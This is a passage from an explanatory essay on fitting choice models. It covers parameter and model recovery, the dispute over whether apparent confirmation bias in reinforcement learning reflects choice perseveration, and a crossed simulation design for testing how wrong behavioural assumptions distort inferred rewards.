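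Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case approach doesn't protect against a wrong model either. It covers every reward in the feasible set but assumes the true one is among them. If the researcher is wrong about the pedestrian's beliefs, the set can contain a collision value of −1.25 and exclude −5.

### Poor recovery and estimates at a bound

The simulated choices in a recovery check come from the fitted model, so that model is exactly right for them, even if it is wrong about real behavior. Poor recovery must therefore come from something other than a wrong model, such as a bug or too little data.

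Estimates at a bound are a better clue, because they come from the real choices. Wilson and Collins say that nonsensical parameter values may mean that the model lacks something important. But correct models produce extreme estimates too. In the earlier example with 20 choices and a β of 1.5, 1.8% of simulated people always took the bar and so had an infinite estimate. If 30% of real participants did so, the researcher would have reason to investigate, although people might just be more consistent than she expected.

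Many wrong models show no such sign. A preference of 1.5 for the bar is well within any sensible bounds, and nothing about it suggests that the person is indifferent.

### Comparing real and simulated choices

A more promising way to test the model is to compare how well it fits the real choices with how well it fits the simulated ones, which the researcher already has. If the model fits the real choices worse than it fits almost all the simulated datasets, it is probably wrong.

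This is a good test, but it is no longer a recovery check, because it compares real choices with simulated ones instead of comparing two sets of parameter values. Two people with the same fitted values can therefore get different results, so the argument above doesn't apply. Wilson and Collins treat this test as a separate step called model validation and say that researchers should never skip it. They prefer comparing patterns of behavior, such as learning curves, to comparing likelihoods.

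Their preference is well founded, since the likelihood can be useless for this purpose. For the person who prefers the bar by 1, has a left-side habit of 1.5 and sees the foods on random sides, the model without a habit gives the bar a 65% chance on every trial. The real choices then have an average log-likelihood of −0.647. The bar also makes up about 65% of the choices simulated from the fitted model, so their average is about −0.647 too. When a softmax model of single choices has freely fitted weights, the log-likelihood of the real data at the best fit always equals the value that the model itself predicts, however wrong the model is.

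Splitting the trials by side exposes the error. In the simulated data, the person takes the bar about 65% of the time on each side, but in the real data, the person takes it 92% of the time on one side and 38% on the other. Ben-Artzi and colleagues found that people tend to repeat a location after a reward, and this tendency is useful for the same reason. Researchers can measure it directly from people's choices, and a model that learns only about colors doesn't predict it.

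In an example from Wilson and Collins, the likelihood is misleading. A model that learns which action suits each of three stimuli gave a higher likelihood to the choices of an agent that couldn't see the stimuli than to those of an agent that followed the model, because the first agent's choices were less noisy. Simulated learning curves revealed the mismatch because the model, when fitted to the first agent, performed better than the agent did.

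Some wrong models pass every comparison of this type. When the bar is always on the left, the habit model and the preference model give each possible sequence of 200 choices the same probability. No statistic can distinguish them, so the researcher has to change the experiment.

### What papers mean by "validation"

Psychologists call a measure valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Programmers often say they are validating a procedure when they test it on cases with known answers. A recovery check is validation in the programmers' sense, but many people who read its results are psychologists.

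Ben-Artzi and colleagues list parameter recovery among three "simulation-based validation steps". The phrase is accurate, but a reader who remembers only "validation" may think the simulations confirmed the interpretation of the main parameter, which weighs the learned value of colors against that of locations. The better evidence for that interpretation comes from participants' real choices, where those whose fitted parameter gave more weight to locations also showed a stronger tendency to repeat a location after a reward.

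Banerjee and colleagues likewise describe a test on 1,000 simulated drivers as validating their approach. They recovered the drivers' tendencies to notice or ignore ice and traffic cones well, but recovered the tendency for parked cars less accurately. Drivers in the model attend to parked cars because hitting one carries a very large penalty, and this hides much of the bias. Banerjee and colleagues say explicitly that they have yet to validate the approach on human behavior.

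When Wilson and Collins call for validation, they mean a comparison with participants' choices, but in other papers the word can refer to a test that doesn't use those choices. A recovery section would be clearer if it said that the fitting procedure recovered the parameters of simulated choosers that follow the model.

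## Experiments in which the data come from a different model

A researcher can measure how far a wrong model distorts its estimates by simulating choices from one model and fitting another to them. She still knows the true values, so she can calculate the error. Psychologists have done this most thoroughly in a dispute over whether people learn more from outcomes that confirm their choices or mostly tend to repeat what they did before.

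### Learning more from good outcomes than bad

In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) had 40 people choose repeatedly between paired symbols, each of which could win or lose a point. Half of the participants saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose, and the other half also saw the rejected symbol's outcome. Everyone made 192 choices, 24 for each of eight pairs. In two pairs, both symbols won half the time. In four pairs, one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the last two, one symbol won 83% of the time and the other 17%, and these probabilities swapped after 12 trials.

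Palminteri and colleagues fitted the learning model from the slot-machine example, but with separate learning rates for outcomes better and worse than expected. People who saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose learned more from good surprises than from bad ones. People who saw both outcomes learned more from good surprises about the chosen symbol and from bad surprises about the rejected one. The researchers concluded that people favor information that supports the choice they made.

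They used recovery checks to test whether the fitting procedure had produced this difference. The correlations between generating and recovered values ranged from 0.70 to 0.89. They also simulated groups of 100 people with fixed learning rates, equal in some groups and unequal in others, and the fit recovered both correctly. This is good evidence that the procedure doesn't turn equal learning rates into unequal ones if people follow the model.

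For the group that saw both outcomes, Palminteri and colleagues also fitted a rival to the confirmation model, in which people tend to repeat their last choice whatever its outcome. It fitted worse, with an average score of 165 against 155 for the confirmation model on a measure that penalizes extra parameters (lower is better). But the rival model's tendency to repeat depended only on the most recent choice between the same two symbols, which turned out to be important.

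### How repetition looks like a learning bias

In 2018, Kentaro Katahira showed that a tendency to repeat choices can make equal learning rates look unequal. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, followed this up with simulations and new data. In their model of repetition, each option has a choice trace C, which rises when the person chooses it and fades when they choose the other:

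C(chosen) ← C + τ(1 − C)

C(other) ← C − τC

The log-odds of choosing A over B are then β(Q(A) − Q(B)) + φ(C(A) − C(B)). Here φ is the strength of the tendency to repeat choices, and τ sets how quickly older choices stop mattering. If τ is 1, only the last choice counts, as in the rival model from 2017. If τ is lower, the tendency builds up over several choices.

Sugawara and Katahira simulated people with both learning rates at 0.5, a β of 0.3, a τ of 0.4 and a φ of 1.5, in a task where each outcome is worth +10 or −10 points. After a first choice that wins, the option's value is 5, which adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing it again. The choice trace is 0.4, which adds another 0.6, for a total of 2.1. After a first choice that loses, the total is −1.5 + 0.6 = −0.9. A model with the same β but no repetition can match these log-odds only with a learning rate of 0.7 for the win and 0.3 for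 the loss, so returning to an option out of habit after a loss looks like learning little from the loss.

The same thing happened when Sugawara and Katahira fitted the model without repetition to 100 whole simulated experiments. The estimated learning rate was clearly higher for good outcomes than for bad ones. Unequal learning rates can also be mistaken for a tendency to repeat choices. They simulated people with a learning rate of 0.5 for good outcomes and 0.2 for bad ones, and no tendency to repeat, then fitted a model with repetition and a single learning rate. The estimates of φ were well above zero. When they swapped the two learning rates, the estimates fell below zero, as if people preferred to switch.

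A combined model, with two learning rates and gradual repetition, recovered the learning bias in simulated people who had one and greatly reduced the false bias in those who only repeated. When simulated people had both a learning bias and a tendency to repeat, the model recovered both.

### New participants and old data

Sugawara and Katahira then ran a version of the 2017 task online with 143 people, who each did it with and without seeing the rejected option's outcome. The learning rates showed the familiar bias when the model left out repetition. The bias disappeared in both conditions under the combined model. It remained when the model's repetition term used only the last choice, which explains why the 2017 comparison had seemed to rule out repetition.

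They also reanalyzed two published datasets, one from Palminteri and colleagues and one from a 2012 study by Yael Niv and colleagues. In the 2012 study, 16 people chose between sure and risky payouts and seemed to learn more from bad outcomes than good ones.

| Data | People | Bias without repetition in the model | Bias in the combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugawara and Katahira, own outcome only | 143 | Toward good outcomes (p < 0.001) | None detected (p = 0.59) |
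| Sugawara and Katahira, both outcomes | 143 | Toward confirmation (p < 0.001) | None detected (p = 0.36) |
| Palminteri and colleagues, own outcome only | 20 | Toward good outcomes (p = 0.03) | None detected (p = 0.88) |
| Palminteri and colleagues, both outcomes | 20 | Toward confirmation (p < 0.001) | Toward confirmation (p = 0.03) |
| Niv and colleagues | 16 | Toward bad outcomes (p = 0.008) | Toward bad outcomes (p = 0.01) |

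The bias in the Niv data hardly changed, and the estimated tendency to repeat was close to zero. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that this task may have weakened habits because it sometimes forced people to take a particular option. For the 2017 data, they conclude that repetition explains most of the behavior and that the original claim isn't supported. This conclusion seems too strong for the group that saw both outcomes, which still showed some confirmation bias.

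The paper's own recovery check also deserves some caution, because its correlations of 0.75 to 0.98 came from simulated sessions of 960 trials each, while the real sessions had only 96.

Palminteri replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022), which pools nine experiments with 363 people and 126,192 trials, from papers on both sides of the dispute. Adding gradual repetition to the model made the confirmation bias significantly smaller. But the bias remained overall and differed from zero in most of the individual experiments.

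### The combined model is biased too

That reply depends on the combined model completely removing the effect of repetition. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, show that it doesn't. For ten experiments from the same four papers, they fitted a model with gradual repetition and equal learning rates to each participant's data. They then simulated 1,001 datasets from each participant's estimates and fitted the combined model to them. Although the simulated people had no learning bias, fitting the combined model produced an apparent bias in nearly every experiment.

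This is estimator bias rather than misspecification, because the combined model includes equal learning rates as a special case. Vidal-Perez and colleagues attribute the bias to a prior that pulls φ toward zero, which is part of the fitting method they adopted from earlier studies, and to unequal learning rates, which then account for the repetition that φ misses. In simulations from the combined model, this method underestimated φ by 0.29 on average and overestimated the difference between the learning rates by 0.031. For comparison, they estimate the average difference in real people at about 0.1.

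The other cause is a shortage of data. Maximum likelihood reduced the false bias but did not eliminate it. In one common task, it remained detectable until each simulated person had made about 7,000 choices, or about 100,000 with the prior. Most of these experiments have a few hundred choices per person.

A recovery check can detect this kind of error only if the researcher simulates people with equal learning rates and a realistic tendency to repeat choices, gives them a realistic number of trials, and looks at bias as well as correlation. These simulated people resemble the null agents that Kim and colleagues built for their pedestrian model.

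Vidal-Perez and colleagues used their simulations as a statistical test. They drew many groups of simulated people, each as large as the real sample, and recorded the average false bias in each group. They counted the bias in the real data as significant only if it was larger than nearly all of these averages. Five of the ten experiments passed, and four passed when the researchers measured the bias relative to a person's overall learning rate. The 2017 group that saw both outcomes passed on both measures. The 2017 group that saw only their own outcomes failed on both, as did the 143 people tested by Sugawara and Katahira. The average bias across all ten experiments was well above the false bias.

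The test may be a little too strict. If someone really has a confirmation bias, a model with equal learning rates will explain part of it as repetition, as in Sugawara and Katahira's simulations. The simulated people will then repeat too much, which inflates the false bias that the real one has to exceed. On balance, the evidence supports a real confirmation bias that is smaller than the 2017 estimates suggested and doesn't show up in every experiment. Palminteri's side also accepts that repetition is real, and *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2025) treats both it and confirmation bias as established in people and examines which would be more useful to have.

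More analysis of the same choices may not do much to distinguish a confirmation bias from repetition. Palminteri and colleagues pointed out that people with a larger confirmation bias settled on a favorite when both symbols were equally good, and were slower to switch when the better symbol changed. Simulated people who only repeat past choices do both too. Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a new task with four options. Two pay well on average and two pay badly, and in each pair one option's payouts vary more. People first learn by choosing between a good and a bad option, seeing both outcomes each time. They then choose, without feedback, between the two good options and between the two bad ones. Someone with a confirmation bias will have overweighted the best payouts of the good options and the worst payouts of the bad ones, so they should prefer the more variable good option and the less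 variable bad option. Someone who only repeats past choices should have no preference within either pair.

### What else an omitted habit distorts

Leaving out repetition also changes the overall learning rate and β. In a Japanese online experiment, 453 people chose between two cartoon monsters for two blocks of 100 trials. Each trial assigned a 15-point win to one monster and a 15-point loss to one monster, sometimes the same one. In one block, the win went to the favored monster 85% of the time, and the loss was assigned at random. The favored monster changed occasionally. In the other block, the loss followed this pattern and the win was assigned at random.

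The model with gradual repetition described these choices best. Fitting a model without repetition gave lower learning rates and a higher β. The researchers then simulated people with known parameter values. When the fitted model left out repetition, a φ of 2, about the median in the experiment, was enough to halve the estimated learning rates. Above that level, the estimate of β was more than double its true value.

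A low learning rate keeps the values of the options steady, so the model keeps favoring the same one. It also shrinks the difference between the values, so β has to rise to compensate. The researchers tested this explanation by fixing one parameter at its true value. Fixing the learning rate removed much of the error in β, but fixing β did not reduce the error in the learning rate.

If patients repeat their choices less than healthy volunteers but value rewards in the same way, a model without repetition will give the patients a lower β, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that they respond less to rewards. The experiment also casts doubt on an earlier finding that people learn faster about outcomes that change often. The model without repetition reproduced this finding for both wins and losses, but when the model included repetition, the finding held only for wins, and weakly. Fitting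 the model without repetition to simulated people whose learning rates were the same in both blocks produced a similar pattern.

For the model with repetition, the recovery correlations were 0.93 for φ, 0.76 for β and 0.70 for the learning rates. Participants repeated the task about six weeks later, and agreement between the two sessions was moderate for φ and β but poor for the learning rates. By the squared-correlation rule from earlier, a recovery correlation of 0.70 would limit agreement for the learning rates to about 0.49, even in people who hadn't changed. The true limit is probably lower, because the simulated parameters were spread evenly over the full range of fitted values. Simulated φ ran from about −11 to 12, much wider than the range where most participants probably fall.

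Wilson and Collins give a similar example in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. They simulated learners that preferred one side and played ten pairs of slot machines for 50 trials each. Fits that left out this preference recovered both the learning rate and β much less accurately than fits that included it.

### Model recovery

Model recovery applies the same idea to the choice between models. The researcher simulates data from each candidate model, fits every model to every dataset, and records which one fits best. The results form a confusion matrix, where each entry is the probability that the column's model fits best when the row's model generated the data. If recovery were perfect, every entry on the diagonal would be 1.

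Wilson and Collins simulated choices between two slot machines from each of five models, then fitted all five to each simulated data set. The models were random choice, staying after a win and switching after a loss, learning the machines' values, repeating past choices, and a combination of learning and repeating. They selected the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is −2 times the log-likelihood plus a penalty of log(n) for each parameter, where n is the number of choices. They always identified the random model correctly from its own data, but identified the combined model correctly only 30% of the time.

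The penalty helps explain this low figure. With 1,000 choices, the penalty is 6.9 points per parameter. The combined model has two more parameters than the learning model, so it has to improve the log-likelihood by 6.9 to be selected. If a simulated player is only slightly inclined to repeat choices, the improvement will often be smaller than that, and the comparison will select the simpler model even though it is wrong.

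A researcher with real data knows which model won and wants to know which one is true. For that she needs the inversion matrix, which she can calculate from the confusion matrix by Bayes' rule:

P(X is true | Y wins) = P(Y wins | X is true) × P(X) / P(Y wins)

Wilson and Collins treat all five models as equally likely beforehand. When the random model wins, the probability that it generated the data is only 54%, because it also wins on many datasets from the other models. The probability is highest, at 97%, when the combined model wins, even though that model was the hardest to recover.

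These probabilities also depend on how many real people each model describes. Suppose model comparison selects a learning-bias model for 80% of people who have the bias and for 20% of people who only repeat their choices. If the two groups are equally large, a person assigned that model has an 80% chance of having the bias. If only one person in ten has the bias, the chance falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%.

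Both matrices change with the simulated parameter values. When Wilson and Collins raised every softmax parameter by 1, which made choices less noisy, the models became much easier to distinguish. Realistic values therefore matter as much here as in parameter recovery.

### Rivals that nobody included

Model recovery can only show whether the models on the list can be told apart. Wilson and Collins call this the elephant in the room, since there are infinitely many other models. The list in the 2017 study, for example, included a model of repetition, but in that model only the last choice matters. Even if the confusion matrix for that list had been perfect, the learning-bias model could still have fit best on data from people with habits that build up gradually.

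When none of the candidate models is correct, the one that fits best may not be the most useful. Wilson and Collins describe a simulation in which a reward-learning agent chooses between two options that swap roles partway through. They fit two incorrect models to its choices. One repeats past choices and ignores rewards, and the other stays after a win and switches after a loss. The model that ignores rewards fits better because the agent's choices tend to come in long runs. But when that model is simulated on its own, its choices never adjust to the swap.

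The dispute over confirmation bias probably also leaves out some rival explanations. Vidal-Perez and colleagues list several other processes that could make people repeat choices. People may assume that when one option gives a reward, the other wouldn't have. Their learning may slow down once a situation seems stable, or it may be noisy. Choosing something may also make them like it more. Any of these could be mistaken for a learning bias, plain repetition, or one of the others.

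Researchers can look for rival models they have missed by replacing part of a model with something more flexible. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) uses neural networks to estimate the most general form of each component of a learning model, then tests whether that component is necessary and sufficient. If the flexible version predicts choices much better than the standard equation, the equation is missing something. Researchers still have to work out what is missing and whether it affects the parameter they want to estimate.

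### Simulated people who plan badly

Skalse and Abate review several earlier attempts to relax the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning about how people plan and choose. Owain Evans and colleagues studied reward inference for people who discount the future roughly hyperbolically in 2016, and Singh and colleagues studied it for people who are sensitive to risk in 2018. A 2021 study by Chan and colleagues covered many kinds of behavior from psychology. It found that a wrong model of behavior can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate.

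In 2020, Freedman and colleagues studied a different mistake, in which the researcher is wrong about which options the person had. In some cases the result was catastrophic. Shah and colleagues had tried in 2019 to avoid such mistakes by learning the model of behavior from data in a separate step, but they ran into significant practical difficulties. More recently, Banerjee and colleagues fitted a standard model to biased planners, in this case simulated drivers who overlook ice.

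A small example shows how much the error depends on the kind of bias. Someone chooses repeatedly between a treat, which they enjoy at once, and a healthy snack, whose benefit arrives 2 steps later on half of the trials and 10 steps later on the rest. The true weights are 2 for the treat and 4 for the health benefit. The researcher assumes softmax choice with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, so her model makes the log-odds of choosing the healthy snack

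w(health) × 0.9ᵗ − w(treat)

where t is the delay. With unlimited data, she can solve for both weights exactly from the log-odds at the two delays. The table gives her estimates for five simulated people with the same true weights.

| How the person really chooses | Treat weight | Health weight | Health ÷ treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model assumes | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Discounts hyperbolically, by 1/(1 + 0.2t) | 1.82 | 3.30 | 1.82 |
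| Ignores anything more than 5 steps away | 4.45 | 7.02 | 1.58 |
| Has a habit that adds 1 to the log-odds of the treat | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| Counts every delayed benefit at 60% of its discounted value | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.20 |

The short-sighted planner appears to care far more about both health and treats than they do. The planning error makes their choices differ sharply between the two delays, and the model can fit that difference only with a large health weight. A large treat weight is then needed to keep the model from predicting too many healthy choices.

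All five fits are perfect because the model has two weights and the task has two delays. Adding a third delay of 5 steps would reveal the mismatch for the short-sighted planner, who would take the healthy snack 59% of the time, while the fitted model predicts 43%. The mismatch for the hyperbolic discounter would be much harder to detect, since the actual rate would be 50% and the predicted rate 53%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,800 choices at the new delay, even if the prediction were exact.

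Adding trials with other delays would not identify the person who undervalues all delayed benefits, even though their estimated ratio is the furthest from the truth. The researcher would need trials where the health benefit is immediate. In those trials, the person would take the healthy snack 88% of the time, while the fitted model predicts 60%.

### A crossed design

The table is a miniature version of a check that researchers could run alongside ordinary parameter recovery:

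1. List the plausible rivals to the intended model, including different habits, planning errors and beliefs.
2. Fit each rival to the real choices, so that its simulated people behave as much like the participants as possible.
3. Simulate the real task from each fitted rival, with the real number of trials.
4. Fit the intended model to every simulated dataset.
5. Compare the estimated reward with the one used in the simulation, separately for each rival.

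Including the intended model among those that generate the data provides an ordinary recovery check as a baseline. Any additional error with the other generating models comes from assuming the wrong model. Vidal-Perez and colleagues used a crossed design with one rival model, which had a tendency to repeat choices and equal learning rates. They tested recovery of the difference between the learning rates instead of the reward.

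Model recovery shows only which model is selected, while the crossed design measures how much error results from using the wrong one. A poor result on one doesn't imply a poor result on the other. In the snack example, the hyperbolic discounter would be very hard to tell from the intended model, but confusing the two changes the ratio of the weights by only 9%. The crossed design also works for rivals that no amount of data from the task could rule out, such as the general undervaluing of delayed benefits. It can't show whether people have that bias, but it does show that the estimated ratio would be 40% too low if they did.

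How to measure the error in step 5 depends on what the reward is for. Across the rivals in the table, the ratio ranges from 1.2 to 2. Because it is always above 1, the fit is reliable enough to tell whether this person values health above the treat, but the ratio varies too much to set the size of a subsidy for healthy snacks. For sequences of actions, equivalent rewards should again count as equal.

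As in model recovery, the results still depend on the list of rivals. A list drawn up in 2017 might have included only repetition of the last choice, and the experiment would have underestimated the danger. The results also depend on the strength of each bias. Fitting the rivals to real choices helps the researcher set that strength, but the data can't determine it well for a rival that they can't distinguish from the intended model. For the person who undervalues delayed benefits, 60% is an assumption, so the researcher should try several values.

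The researcher also has to define the true reward for the rival model before starting the experiment. In the table, the pull toward the treat counts as a habit, but someone who sees it as a liking for treats would call the estimate of 3 correct.

Computing time also limits the design. With 1,001 simulated datasets for each of 143 participants, a single rival model takes more than 143,000 fits. That is manageable for a learning model with five parameters. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher may only have time to test a few rivals on a few dozen simulated people. She would do best to start with the rivals that could change her conclusion, even if she finds others more likely.
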